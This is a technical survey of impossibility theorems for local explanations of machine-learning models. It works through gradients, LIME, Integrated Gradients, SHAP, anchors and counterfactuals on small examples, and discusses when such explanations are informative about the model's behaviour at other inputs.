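# Impossibility theorems for local explanations of complex models

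## What a local explanation is and what a theorem about it can say

A local post-hoc explanation, or local explanation for short, is an account of one output of a trained machine-learning model, computed after the fact. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the explanation might be the applicant's income. If an image classifier labels a photograph "gazelle", the explanation might be a heat map of the pixels that mattered most. Over the past decade, researchers have proposed dozens of ways to produce local explanations. A smaller body of work consists of theorems about the limits of these explanations. The theorems show that, under assumptions that vary from one theorem to another, local explanations carry no reliable information about the model's other outputs, or change sharply when the input barely changes, or have to be too long for anyone to read.

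In these theorems, a model is a given function $f$, regardless of how it was trained. Its input is a list of $d$ numbers called features, such as income, age or the brightness of each pixel. Its output is a score, such as an estimated probability of default. If the application needs a label, such as "grant" or "refuse", a threshold converts the score into one. The explained point, written $x_0$, is the input whose output someone wants to understand.

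### What people want from an explanation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, imagine a doctor whose model predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can use medical knowledge to decide whether to trust the prediction. Explanations can also expose a bad model. In another of their examples, a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right on 94% of held-out examples, but the explanation of one prediction put weight on words like "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, a pattern there is no reason to expect outside the dataset.

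Lawyers have approached explanations from the point of view of the person affected by a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) says that this person may want to understand the decision, contest it, or learn what would have to change to get a better result next time. A change to the input that would lead to a better decision is called recourse. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) adds the search for spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray image that the model might respond to.

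Nearly all of these uses depend on how the model behaves at inputs other than the one explained. An applicant who raises her income gives the bank's model a different input, and the watermark question is about what the model would do if the watermark were removed. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, build their theory on the observation that people use an explanation to form expectations about the model at other points, usually nearby ones, and that without further assumptions none of those expectations has to be true.

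### The main methods, worked on one small function

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ on the unit square is simple enough to understand without an explanation, so it is convenient for checking what each method computes. At the point $x_0 = (1,1)$, its output is 1.

The simplest method returns the gradient, the list of partial derivatives at $x_0$. Here the gradient at any point is $(x_2, x_1)$, so at $(1,1)$ it is $(1,1)$: lower either feature by a tiny amount and the output drops by the same amount. For images, people display the gradient as a heat map, and the maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives fluctuate at very small scales. They followed the derivatives for a single pixel between two images that look identical to a person, and the values swung sharply although the model classified every image along the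 way correctly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_0 + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

They saw little improvement beyond about 50 copies. For the product function the noise cancels on average and SmoothGrad gives $(1,1)$ again.

LIME (Ribeiro et al., 2016) fits a small linear model around $x_0$. It switches off parts of the input (deleting words, greying out patches of an image), queries $f$ on each altered version, and runs a least-squares regression that gives more weight to versions closer to $x_0$. The weight is given by the kernel $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance from $x_0$ and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. A cap on the number of features keeps the result readable. If switching a feature off sets it to zero, the altered versions of $(1,1)$ are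 the corners of the square, with outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1. A regression with an intercept, counting each corner once and using straight-line distance, then gives both features the coefficient $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$. This coefficient depends on the user's choice of $\sigma$. It is near 1 for a very narrow kernel, 0.73 at $\sigma = 1$, and near 0.5 for a very wide kernel.

Gradients have a blind spot that Integrated Gradients repairs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a one-feature function that climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At the input 2 the gradient is zero, though the feature is plainly why the output is 1 and not 0. So they compare $x_0$ with a baseline $b$, a reference input such as an all-black image, and add up the gradient along the straight line between the two:

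$$\phi_i = (x_{0,i} - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + t(x_0 - b)\bigr)\,dt.$$

The result is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each feature a score for its contribution. It is also complete, meaning that the scores sum to the output at $x_0$ minus the output at the baseline (or minus the average output, if the baseline is a distribution of inputs). For the product, starting from $(0,0)$, the derivative at stage $t$ is $t$ for both features, and integrating gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. With $(1,0)$ as the baseline, the scores become $(0,1)$, because only $x_2$ changes along the path. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use this example to show that the two results are answers to different comparison questions.

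SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, reveal the features of $x_0$ one at a time, record how much the expected output moves when feature $j$ appears, and average that movement over all orders of revealing. In a formula,

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

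where $v(S)$ is the expected output once the features in $S$ have their values from $x_0$. Lundberg and Lee define that expectation by conditioning on the known features, and then assume independence between features to make it easier to compute. The simplification yields the interventional version, $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_{0,S}, X_{\bar S})]$, which draws the remaining features $X_{\bar S}$ from the data without regard to the ones already fixed. It is the version that matters most for the theorems.

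Suppose the two features of the product function $f$ are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The expected output is 0.25 when neither feature is fixed, 0.5 when one is fixed at 1, and 1 when both are. Fixing $x_1$ first raises the expected output by 0.25, and fixing it second raises it by 0.5. Its score is the average of the two, 0.375, and by symmetry $x_2$ gets the same score. The scores sum to 0.75, which is the output at $(1,1)$ minus the average output. If the two features were always equal in the data, interventional SHAP would still evaluate $f$ at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, inputs that never occur.

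Integrated Gradients and SHAP can give different attributions even with the same baseline. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients credits $x_1$ with the whole change, while the Shapley rule used by SHAP splits it evenly between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, acknowledged that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective.

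The remaining two methods explain labels. Suppose the label is "yes" when $x_1x_2$ exceeds 0.5. An anchor is an if-then rule that $x_0$ satisfies. Its precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same label as $x_0$, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, designed these rules because readers of LIME's output could not tell where it applied. For example, a reader who sees "not" count as positive in one film review may wrongly assume that it does in the next. A rule such as "credit score at most 649, so bad loan" makes clear which inputs it covers. With the same even odds as before, the rule "$x_1 = 1$" has precision 1/2 and coverage 1/2, and the rule "$x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$" has precision 1 and coverage 1/4. Ribeiro and colleagues require high precision, 0.95 in their examples, which only the longer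 rule meets. Günther and colleagues allow any stated precision, so for them "$x_1 = 1$" is an anchor of precision 1/2.

A counterfactual is an input with a different label from $x_0$. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. Their ideal is the smallest change that flips the label, though they think several varied changes are often more helpful. Günther and colleagues call any counterfactual weak, and call it strong if no other is closer to $x_0$. In the example, $(0,1)$ is a counterfactual. If inputs can only be 0 or 1, it ties with $(1,0)$ for nearest, so it is strong. On the whole square it is only weak, because the label already flips at about $(0.71, 0.71)$, which is 0.41 from $x_0$, while $(0,1)$ is 1 away. If a counterfactual is strong, every point closer to $x_0$ has the same label as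 $x_0$. Practical software searches heuristically, so it cannot guarantee this.

So a single output of a trivial function has the explanations $(1,1)$, $(0.5,0.5)$, $(0.375,0.375)$, a rule that holds half the time, and the point $(0,1)$. Each is correct by its own definition, and practitioners encounter the same sort of disagreement on real models.

### What the recipient already knows

The product $x_1x_2$ and the average $(x_1+x_2)/2$ both output 1 at $(1,1)$, and Integrated Gradients from $(0,0)$ gives both the scores $(0.5,0.5)$. If $x_1$ drops to 0 while $x_2$ stays at 1, the product falls to 0 but the average falls only to 0.5. Someone who knows only the output, the scores and that the model is a neural network cannot tell which of the two functions it computes, so they cannot predict the effect of this change. If they knew the model was linear, they could rule out the product and recover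 the average exactly.

The function class is the set of all functions the model might be, given what the recipient already knows. Linear functions form a small class. A rich class has no limit on complexity, so a function in it can be altered in a tiny region, left unchanged elsewhere, and still belong to the class. Other classes fall in between because they limit how complex a function may be, and two such limits recur in the theorems.

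We can picture a function of two features as a landscape, with the output as height. A Lipschitz bound caps how fast the output can change as the input moves, so it limits the steepness. With a cap of 1, walking ten metres changes your height by at most ten metres. The slope can still change sharply over a very short distance, from uphill to downhill. A curvature bound, written $\beta$, caps how fast the gradient can change as the input moves, so the slope a short step away has to resemble the slope here.

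The corrugations do real damage to a gradient explanation. Subtract $0.001\sin(1000(x_1 - 1))$ from the product. The new function never differs from the old one by more than 0.001, and its output at $(1,1)$ is still exactly 1, but its gradient there is $(0,1)$ instead of $(1,1)$. A Lipschitz bound of 2.3 lets this function through. Any curvature bound below 1,000 keeps it out. For the plain product $\beta = 1$ is enough, and a recipient who knew that could put the gradient to work, because a curvature bound implies

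$$\bigl|f(x) - f(x_0) - \nabla f(x_0)\cdot(x - x_0)\bigr| \le \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\|x - x_0\|^2.$$

At $(0.9, 0.9)$ the gradient predicts 0.8 with an error of at most 0.01, and the true output is 0.81. Without that error bound, knowing the original point and the model's output and gradient there would not have constrained the output at $(0.9, 0.9)$.

### What an impossibility theorem asserts

An impossibility theorem about explanations typically shows that no method with certain properties succeeds at a certain task for every function in a certain class. A common way to prove one is to extend the example of the product and the average above, by finding two functions in the class that agree at $x_0$ and receive the same explanation there but behave differently elsewhere. Any conclusion the recipient draws from the explanation about that behaviour is wrong for one of the two.

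An impossibility theorem must include a condition on the class of models. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that no such theorem can hold without one, since most attribution methods identify a linear model correctly.

A practitioner may find it unfair to require that a method work for every function, since her own model may be well-behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues answer that success on some model is far too easy. Someone who ignores the explanation and always says that more income helps will be right about every model in which more income helps. Statisticians likewise require a test's 5% false-alarm rate to hold for every process that fits the null hypothesis, because nobody knows which process produced the data. This seems right, but if training reliably produces well-behaved functions, the class in the theorem is larger than it needs to be. The practitioner would have to establish that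 her model is well-behaved, and the explanation alone will not do that. Some of the theorems also partly answer this objection by proving failure for every function in the class, including the well-behaved ones, as long as the recipient cannot rule out the badly behaved ones.

Günther and colleagues suspect that a single general fact lies behind many of these results. They conjecture informally that if a function has useful local explanations at all data points, then the function must already be simple. The field originally aimed to explain any classifier, but the existing guarantees cover simple cases. For example, both LIME and SHAP recover the coefficients of a linear function. A very complicated function can still have regions where a gradient explains it well. But if the conjecture holds, such a function lacks useful explanations at some data points, and people want explanations precisely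 when a model is too complicated to read. To prove anything about the conjecture, they need more precise definitions of "useful" and "simple". They follow learning theory in defining simplicity for a function class rather than an individual function. They replace usefulness with a minimal requirement that the explanation narrow down the model's outputs on other inputs further than the prediction at $x_0$ already did.

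## What it means for an explanation to be informative

Proving that a method fails to narrow down a model's other outputs requires a precise definition of "informative". Günther and colleagues published one in August 2025 and replaced it on 30 November 2026, in a revision that also retitled the paper *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* Both definitions compare what a recipient could believe about the model before and after reading the explanation, but they measure the change differently.

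### From the class to the sample

The recipient starts with the function class $\mathcal{F}$, which can represent different kinds of background knowledge. It might contain all differentiable functions that pass through a given set of training points, or all decision trees of depth at most three. (A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of questions such as "is income below £30,000?" and gives the same output to all inputs that reach the same endpoint. Its depth is the largest number of questions on any path.) The true model $f$ is in $\mathcal{F}$.

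The recipient then learns the output at $x_0$. This eliminates every function with a different output there and leaves

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}.$$

Next comes the explanation, written $\mathcal{E}(f, x_0)$. It eliminates every remaining function that would have received a different explanation:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}.$$

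Some methods allow several valid explanations of one output. For example, many different anchors may fit. A function then stays in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ if the explanation the recipient got would also be valid for that function.

This idealised recipient knows exactly how the explanation method works and can compute what it would have produced for every function in an infinite class. This makes negative results stronger, because if she cannot infer something about the model from the explanation, an ordinary loan applicant cannot either.

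An explanation is trivial if $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ are the same set, and non-trivial if $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ is smaller, even by a single function. This is a very weak requirement when the class is infinite, because the remaining functions may still include every behavior that the eliminated ones could show.

The newer definition is based on the functions' outputs on $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ drawn at random from the data distribution. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability over the sample, some function in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ produces a pattern of outputs $(g(x_1), \dots, g(x_n))$ that no function in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ produces. For instance, if the sample is five other loan applicants, the explanation might let the recipient rule out that the model would grant all five loans.

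Larger samples can only make it easier for an explanation to be informative, because a pattern of outputs that is impossible on $n$ inputs stays impossible when another input and its output are added. A method is fully uninformative if its explanations are uninformative at every finite sample size, for every function in the class and almost every explained point. Even with a sample of a million applicants, the explanation would then give the recipient no reason to rule out any pattern of outputs the model might produce.

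### Trying the definition on easy cases

Suppose a software vendor explains each decision by naming the applicant's largest feature value. This explanation is trivial because it depends on the applicant but not on the model, so every function in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ would have received the same one. A careful statistical analysis of the data around $x_0$ that doesn't use the model would also be a trivial explanation, as would a plausible story that the vendor made up.

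An explanation that just repeats the prediction, $\mathcal{E}(f, x_0) = f(x_0)$, depends on the model but is trivial, because the recipient has already used the prediction to get from $\mathcal{F}$ to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$.

A gradient passes the test when the recipient knows that the model is linear. Suppose the output at $(1,1)$ is 1. Many linear functions fit this, and their outputs at another point, such as $(0.2, 0.6)$, can take almost any value. If the gradient is $(0.5, 0.5)$, the only function that fits is the average of the two features, so the output at $(0.2, 0.6)$ must be 0.4.

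A decision tree of depth three has constant output between its boundaries, so its gradient is zero at almost every point. A gradient of zero at $x_0$ is still a non-trivial explanation, because it rules out trees with a boundary exactly through $x_0$, for which the explanation would have been "undefined".

But take any eliminated tree and any finite sample. Suppose the applicant earns exactly £30,000, the tree has a boundary there that sends everyone who earns £30,000 or more to the right, and the nearest lower income in the sample is £28,500. If the boundary moves to £29,000, the applicant and everyone in the sample still go the same way, so their outputs don't change. The new tree is no deeper, and its boundary no longer runs through $x_0$, so it belongs to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. Günther and colleagues make this adjustment for every boundary that runs through $x_0$. Every pattern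 that an eliminated tree could produce is therefore still possible, so the gradient is uninformative.

How informative an explanation is depends heavily on what the recipient already knows about the model. Someone who knows that the model is linear can conclude from a gradient of zero that everyone gets the same output, while someone who knows that it is a decision tree of depth three learns almost nothing from the same gradient.

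More background knowledge doesn't always make an explanation more informative, though. If every function in the class is linear with gradient $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, the gradient is trivial again, because the recipient already knew it and could identify the function from the output at $x_0$ alone.

The idea that an explanation should add something to the prediction predates this definition. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) studies neural networks that classify graphs, such as molecules, and return the part of the graph that supports the label. It proposes the weak requirement that any two different classifiers should give different explanations for at least one graph to which they give the same label.

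The counterexample uses two simple classifiers. One outputs yes if the graph contains an edge, and the other outputs yes if no node is isolated. The explanation is the smallest part of the graph that would get the same label by itself. When both classifiers output yes, any single edge is a valid explanation for either one, and when both output no, any single node is. A user could read the explanations of all the graphs on which the two agree and still not know which classifier she has.

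This failure is harder to fix than a single uninformative explanation, because collecting more explanations of the same kind doesn't help. It is also narrower, because it concerns one pair of classifiers and not a whole class. Azzolin and colleagues show that common training objectives for these networks reward such minimal pieces, at least if the network is perfectly accurate. A stricter rule, which also requires the label to stay the same when other parts of the graph are added back, does separate the two classifiers. On a triangle, an explanation of the edge classifier then still needs only one edge, but an explanation of the isolated-node classifier needs two.

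### The first version: fitting random labels

The 2025 definition used Rademacher complexity, a standard tool of learning theory that measures how well a function class can fit pure noise. Draw $n$ inputs, toss a coin to label each one $+1$ or $-1$, and choose the function in the class whose outputs agree best with the labels. Rademacher complexity is the average agreement:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\sigma}\, \sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i),$$

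where $\sigma_i$ is the label of the $i$-th input. A class with only one function has complexity 0, because a fixed function agrees with coin tosses only by luck. The class of all functions with outputs between $-1$ and $1$ has complexity 1. Under the old definition, an explanation was informative if $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$.

One example is the class of linear functions of one feature between 0 and 1, with slopes between $-1$ and $1$, whose output at $x_0 = 1$ is known to be 1. Given one random input $x_1$ with a random label, the best choice of slope gains $|x_1 - 1|$ over chance. For uniform inputs, this gain averages 1/2, so $R_1(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}) = 1/2$. Also revealing the gradient leaves only one possible function, which reduces the complexity to 0.

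A drop in Rademacher complexity always means that the explanation is informative in the newer sense. If no pattern of outputs had disappeared, both classes would fit every set of labels equally well, and their complexities would be equal. The revised paper still uses this implication to prove that gradients are informative for linear functions.

An explanation can rule out functions without being informative in this sense. Suppose a bank's model can refuse a loan ($-1$), refer the application to a human ($0$) or grant the loan ($+1$), and the recipient knows nothing else about it. If an explanation reveals that the model never refers anyone, it rules out every pattern that contains a 0. An applicant might well want to know this. But the coin tosses only produce labels of $+1$ and $-1$, and the functions that fit those labels best never output 0, so the complexity is 1 both before and after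 the explanation.

So Rademacher complexity can miss real information, which makes it a poor basis for saying that an explanation contains none. It is also awkward for functions with unbounded outputs, because both complexities can then be infinite, which is why Günther and colleagues mostly assumed bounded outputs in the first version. Replacing the definition required few changes to the negative results. Their proofs already worked by finding a function in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ with the same outputs on the whole sample, as in the argument about trees, and used Rademacher complexity only in the last step.

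### Faithful explanations can be uninformative

Researchers often judge explanations by whether they are faithful to the model, but they measure this in several ways. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) splits faithfulness into two properties. Consistency is the probability that another input with the same explanation has the same label. Sufficiency is the probability that another input to which the explanation applies has the same label, even if that input received a different explanation. Suppose a model labels a landscape photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Sufficiency is perfect only if the model labels every photograph with a zebra in it "savannah", including those for which the explanation was "contains a baobab tree".

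SHAP is perfectly consistent by this standard. Its scores sum to the output minus the average output, and the average is the same for every input, so two inputs with identical scores must have identical outputs. Yet Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative on decision trees of unlimited depth.

The two results are compatible because consistency concerns recovering the label at the explained point. Dasgupta and colleagues show that it equals the accuracy of someone who sees only the explanation and guesses the label from it. In the framework of Günther and colleagues, the recipient already has the label. Attaching the prediction to any explanation makes that explanation perfectly consistent.

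Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as a stronger demand than faithfulness. This is right if "faithful" means only that the explanation depends on the model. An informative explanation must also depend on the model, but an explanation that only repeats the model's prediction does so without giving the recipient any new information.

The claim fails for consistency, however. A linear classifier has the same gradient at every input. If it labels half the inputs positive and half negative, two inputs with the same gradient share a label only half the time, so the gradient's consistency is 1/2. Yet that gradient and the score at $x_0$ together determine the entire function, so informativeness and consistency are better treated as different measures.

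Even two measures of faithfulness can give opposite scores to the same explanation. Suppose a classifier labels every graph with an edge as positive, and an explanation of its output on a triangle highlights one edge. Every graph containing an edge gets the same label, so the explanation has perfect consistency and sufficiency. Azzolin and colleagues use a measure that also depends on whether damaging the highlighted part changes the label. Removing one edge from a triangle leaves two others, so the label stays the same and the explanation gets a faithfulness score of zero.

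### Necessary for what?

Günther and colleagues argue that an explanation must be informative to be useful, but that informativeness is not sufficient. The second claim is easy to accept, because they deliberately leave open what the information consists of and how a person could extract it. If someone encrypted the gradient of a linear model, the result would still count as informative, because an ideal recipient could work out which function had produced it. The definition is also yes-or-no, so an explanation counts as informative even if it only excludes one odd pattern on a tiny fraction of samples.

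Scientists who use machine learning to study nature often want to learn about the phenomenon that the model predicts, not just about the model. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation don't justify conclusions about how the phenomenon works. They argue that the two together can support candidate hypotheses, which then need outside corroboration.

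Whether an explanation needs to be informative depends on its purpose. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves someone's decisions. In their running example, a physician decides whether to perform an invasive biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a biopsy that finds none scores 0, and not performing a biopsy scores 0.5.

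Günther and colleagues prove that an ideal physician, who has all the patient data and knows exactly how they relate to the disease, gains nothing from any explanation that depends only on those data and the prediction. If explanations help real physicians, they do so by drawing attention to something in the data that the physicians would otherwise have overlooked or misjudged. A program that circles the brightest spot on a chest X-ray might do that without using the diagnostic model. Such a circle could save a patient's life, even though it is trivial under Günther and colleagues' definition.

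An explanation must be informative to help people learn about the model, but it can improve decisions about a patient without being informative. These purposes are easy to confuse because the same heat map can serve both.

There is little evidence, though, that explanations serve the second purpose well. Guo and colleagues estimated from hospital records and X-rays that ideal use of the patient data would raise the average score by about 0.12, roughly 25% more than a physician could achieve by treating all patients alike. LIME and SHAP explanations alone could provide much less of this gain, and less than examples of similar patients could. Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI assistance. About half the studies provided explanations, which did not significantly improve the decisions.

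### Does a reason have to be a forecast?

One could object that the approach answers the wrong question. Someone refused a loan wants to know why, and may not be interested in what the model would do with a random sample of other applicants.

Earlier work by two of the same researchers supports the objection. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue that researchers should state which question an explanation answers, since no single explanation can answer all of them. They think most feature attributions fail this test, because the methods are all presented as finding the "important" features but give different answers. They count counterfactuals among the few successes, and say explicitly that a counterfactual applies to one data point and need not apply to others.

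Now suppose the woman learns that the bank would have granted the loan if her income had been £45,000 and everything else the same. This is a true statement about the model at another input, but a random sample from a continuous distribution will almost surely miss that exact input. If the class is rich, the statement rules out no pattern on the sample. The counterfactual is therefore uninformative under this definition, even though it describes the model at the other input she cares about most.

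I think this is a real limitation of testing explanations on random samples, but the example supports the objection less than it seems to. By the time the woman reapplies, she will be some months older, her savings will have changed, and her income may be £45,200. Even the most personal use of an explanation therefore involves a forecast, because she needs to know whether the model would also grant the loan at inputs near the counterfactual. If the model class is rich, nothing she has learned implies that it would.

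Günther and colleagues reply similarly, since their theory is based on the observation that people use explanations to predict the model's other outputs. People seem to use ordinary reasons this way too. "We refused you because your income is low" differs from "we refused you because you applied on a Tuesday" only if a different income would have affected the decision and a different weekday would not.

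They also cite work on what people use explanations for. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) argues that people develop trust in a model in order to anticipate its behaviour when something is at stake. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a classifier that is right only half the time, no better than chance. An explanation reveals that it is more likely to be right about some groups of people than others. The classifier is no more accurate than before, but users can now better tell when to rely on it. Jacovi and colleagues count users' ability to predict the model's output on particular inputs as one sign that trust has achieved its goal, but not as proof that users trust the model.

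*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) reports a user study of LIME and SHAP that included this kind of prediction. Participants understood SHAP explanations significantly less well for inputs near the model's decision boundary, which is where a narrowly refused applicant would be. Studies like this mostly show that researchers regard prediction as a purpose of explanations, and are weaker evidence about what applicants want.

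The definition cannot accommodate reasons that concern how a program computes its output. Two programs can compute the same function by different steps. For example, one might read an applicant's postcode and then discard it, while the other never reads it, and the two would still agree on every applicant's score. A regulator could reasonably care about the difference. But $\mathcal{F}$ is a set of functions, so the two programs are a single member of it, and telling them apart cannot make an explanation informative under the definition.

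## Which explanations stay informative as functions grow more complex

Günther and colleagues apply their definition to gradients, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals. They find that in most cases the explanation is fully uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model belongs to a rich class, but informative if she knows that it belongs to a simpler one. Perfect anchors, whose precision is exactly 1, and strong counterfactuals stay informative even on the rich classes.

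| Explanation | Fully uninformative on | Informative on |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions; functions with only a gradient bound; all polynomials | Functions with bounded gradient and curvature; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Trees of unlimited depth; additive models built from such trees | Trees of bounded depth |
| Imperfect anchor (precision between 0 and 1) | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees of bounded depth |
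| Perfect anchor (precision 1) | None of the classes studied | Trees of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | Trees of unlimited depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions | Trees of bounded depth; functions with a Lipschitz bound, if the counterfactual's score is included |
| Strong counterfactual | None of the classes studied | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions |

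These results assume that features vary continuously, so a random sample almost surely contains nobody with exactly the same income as the applicant at $x_0$.

The proofs of failure work like the argument about gradients on trees of depth three. Each proof takes any function $g$ in the class that has the right output at $x_0$ and alters it so that it receives the same explanation as the true model $f$ but keeps its own outputs on the sample. If this works for every $g$, the explanation rules out no pattern.

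### Changing a gradient without changing the outputs

Suppose a model $g$ scores loan applicants on one feature, income, scaled so that 0 to 1 covers £0 to £100,000. It ignores the income and outputs 0.5 for everyone. The applicant earns £30,000, so $x_0 = 0.3$. Write $t = x - x_0$ for the signed distance from $x_0$, and add to $g$ the term

$$h(t) = c\,t\,\Bigl(1 - \bigl(\tfrac{t}{\delta}\bigr)^2\Bigr)^2 \quad\text{for } |t| \le \delta, \qquad h(t) = 0 \text{ beyond.}$$

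Its slope is

$$h'(t) = c\,\Bigl(1 - \bigl(\tfrac{t}{\delta}\bigr)^2\Bigr)\Bigl(1 - 5\bigl(\tfrac{t}{\delta}\bigr)^2\Bigr).$$

At $t = 0$ the term is zero but its slope is $c$. At distance $\delta$ both the term and its slope are zero, so it joins the flat part without a kink. It peaks at $t = \delta/\sqrt{5}$, at a height of about $0.286\,c\,\delta$.

With $c = 100$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the output changes by at most about 0.029, and only for incomes within £100 of the applicant's, but the gradient at $x_0$ rises from 0 to 100. Taken at face value, that gradient would imply that another £1,000 of income raises the score by 1, yet the altered model still outputs 0.5 at £31,000.

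If someone in the sample earns £30,040, a $\delta$ of 0.0001 keeps the alteration within £10 of the applicant's income, so that person's score does not change. A small enough $\delta$ exists for any finite sample, because nobody in it has exactly the applicant's income.

In the general proof, $c$ is the difference between the gradients of $f$ and $g$ at $x_0$. The altered $g$ then has the same gradient as $f$ at $x_0$, while its outputs at $x_0$ and on the sample are unchanged. With several features, $c$ is a vector and the added term is $c\cdot(x-x_0)\,(1-\|x-x_0\|^2/\delta^2)^2$. Günther and colleagues get the same effect by pasting a small piece of $f$ into $g$ around $x_0$ and smoothing the join.

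Knowing that a model is almost linear doesn't make its gradient informative. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for the class of functions within some distance $\varepsilon$ of a linear function, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The example above stays within 0.03 of a flat line, but its gradient at $x_0$ is 100. Two ordinary predictions would be far more useful. If a model of income stays within 0.03 of a straight line, its outputs at £0 and £100,000 determine the slope of that line to within 0.06 per £100,000.

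A cap on the gradient forbids only some of these alterations. Suppose the cap is 1, and at $x_0$ the slope of $g$ is 0.9 while the slope of the true model is $-0.9$. The added term must then contribute a slope of $-1.8$ at $x_0$. The term $h$ can do this, but further out its own slope reaches $+1.44$, which brings the total to 2.34 and exceeds the cap.

A different shape avoids the problem. It rises very gently, drops at the required slope over a very short stretch around $x_0$, and rises gently back to zero. The shorter the drop, the less height there is to recover, so the gentle parts can be as gentle as necessary. One such term is

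$$\tfrac{1}{k}\tanh\bigl(k\,c\cdot(x-x_0)\bigr)\,\varphi(x),$$

where $k$ is large and $\varphi$ equals 1 at $x_0$ and fades to 0 close by, before it reaches any sampled input. Günther and colleagues use a sine instead of tanh. As written, that step of their proof fails, because the slope of the sine wave also swings to $+1.8$ and brings the total to 2.7. Replacing the sine with tanh repairs the proof, and the theorem stands.

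Polynomials are much more rigid than differentiable functions in general, because changing one in a small region also changes it elsewhere. But a polynomial of high enough degree can pass through any finite list of points and also have any chosen gradient at $x_0$. So if the recipient knows only that the model is a polynomial of some degree, the gradient again rules out no pattern.

### What a curvature bound adds

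The term $h$ with $c = 100$ and $\delta = 0.001$ has a second derivative of up to $8c/\delta = 800{,}000$ in magnitude. Any added term that changes the slope by 100 at $x_0$ and leaves it unchanged 0.001 away must have a second derivative of at least 100,000 in magnitude somewhere between. A bound of 1,000 on the second derivative would therefore rule out any such change to the flat model.

Once tiny alterations are ruled out, a gradient does restrict nearby outputs. Suppose the applicant's score is 0.5, the gradient is 1 and the recipient knows that $\beta = 10$. By the error bound for gradients, someone who earns £10,000 more must score between 0.55 and 0.65, and anyone who earns up to £20,000 more must score above 0.5. Before seeing the gradient, the recipient could not distinguish the model from its mirror image $2f(x_0) - f$, which obeys the same bounds and gives these people scores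 below 0.5. The gradient rules out that pattern. Even a gradient of zero rules out patterns in which scores rise quickly near $x_0$.

Günther and colleagues bound both the gradient and the curvature, but this argument relies on the curvature bound. A bound can also be too loose to be useful. With $\beta = 100{,}000$, for example, the guarantee of a higher score covers only people who earn up to £2 more.

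Suppose the recipient knows only that the gradient is bounded. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient explanation becomes informative in this case if it includes a radius around $x_0$ and a guaranteed limit on how fast the gradient can change within that radius. The limit does not have to hold outside the radius.

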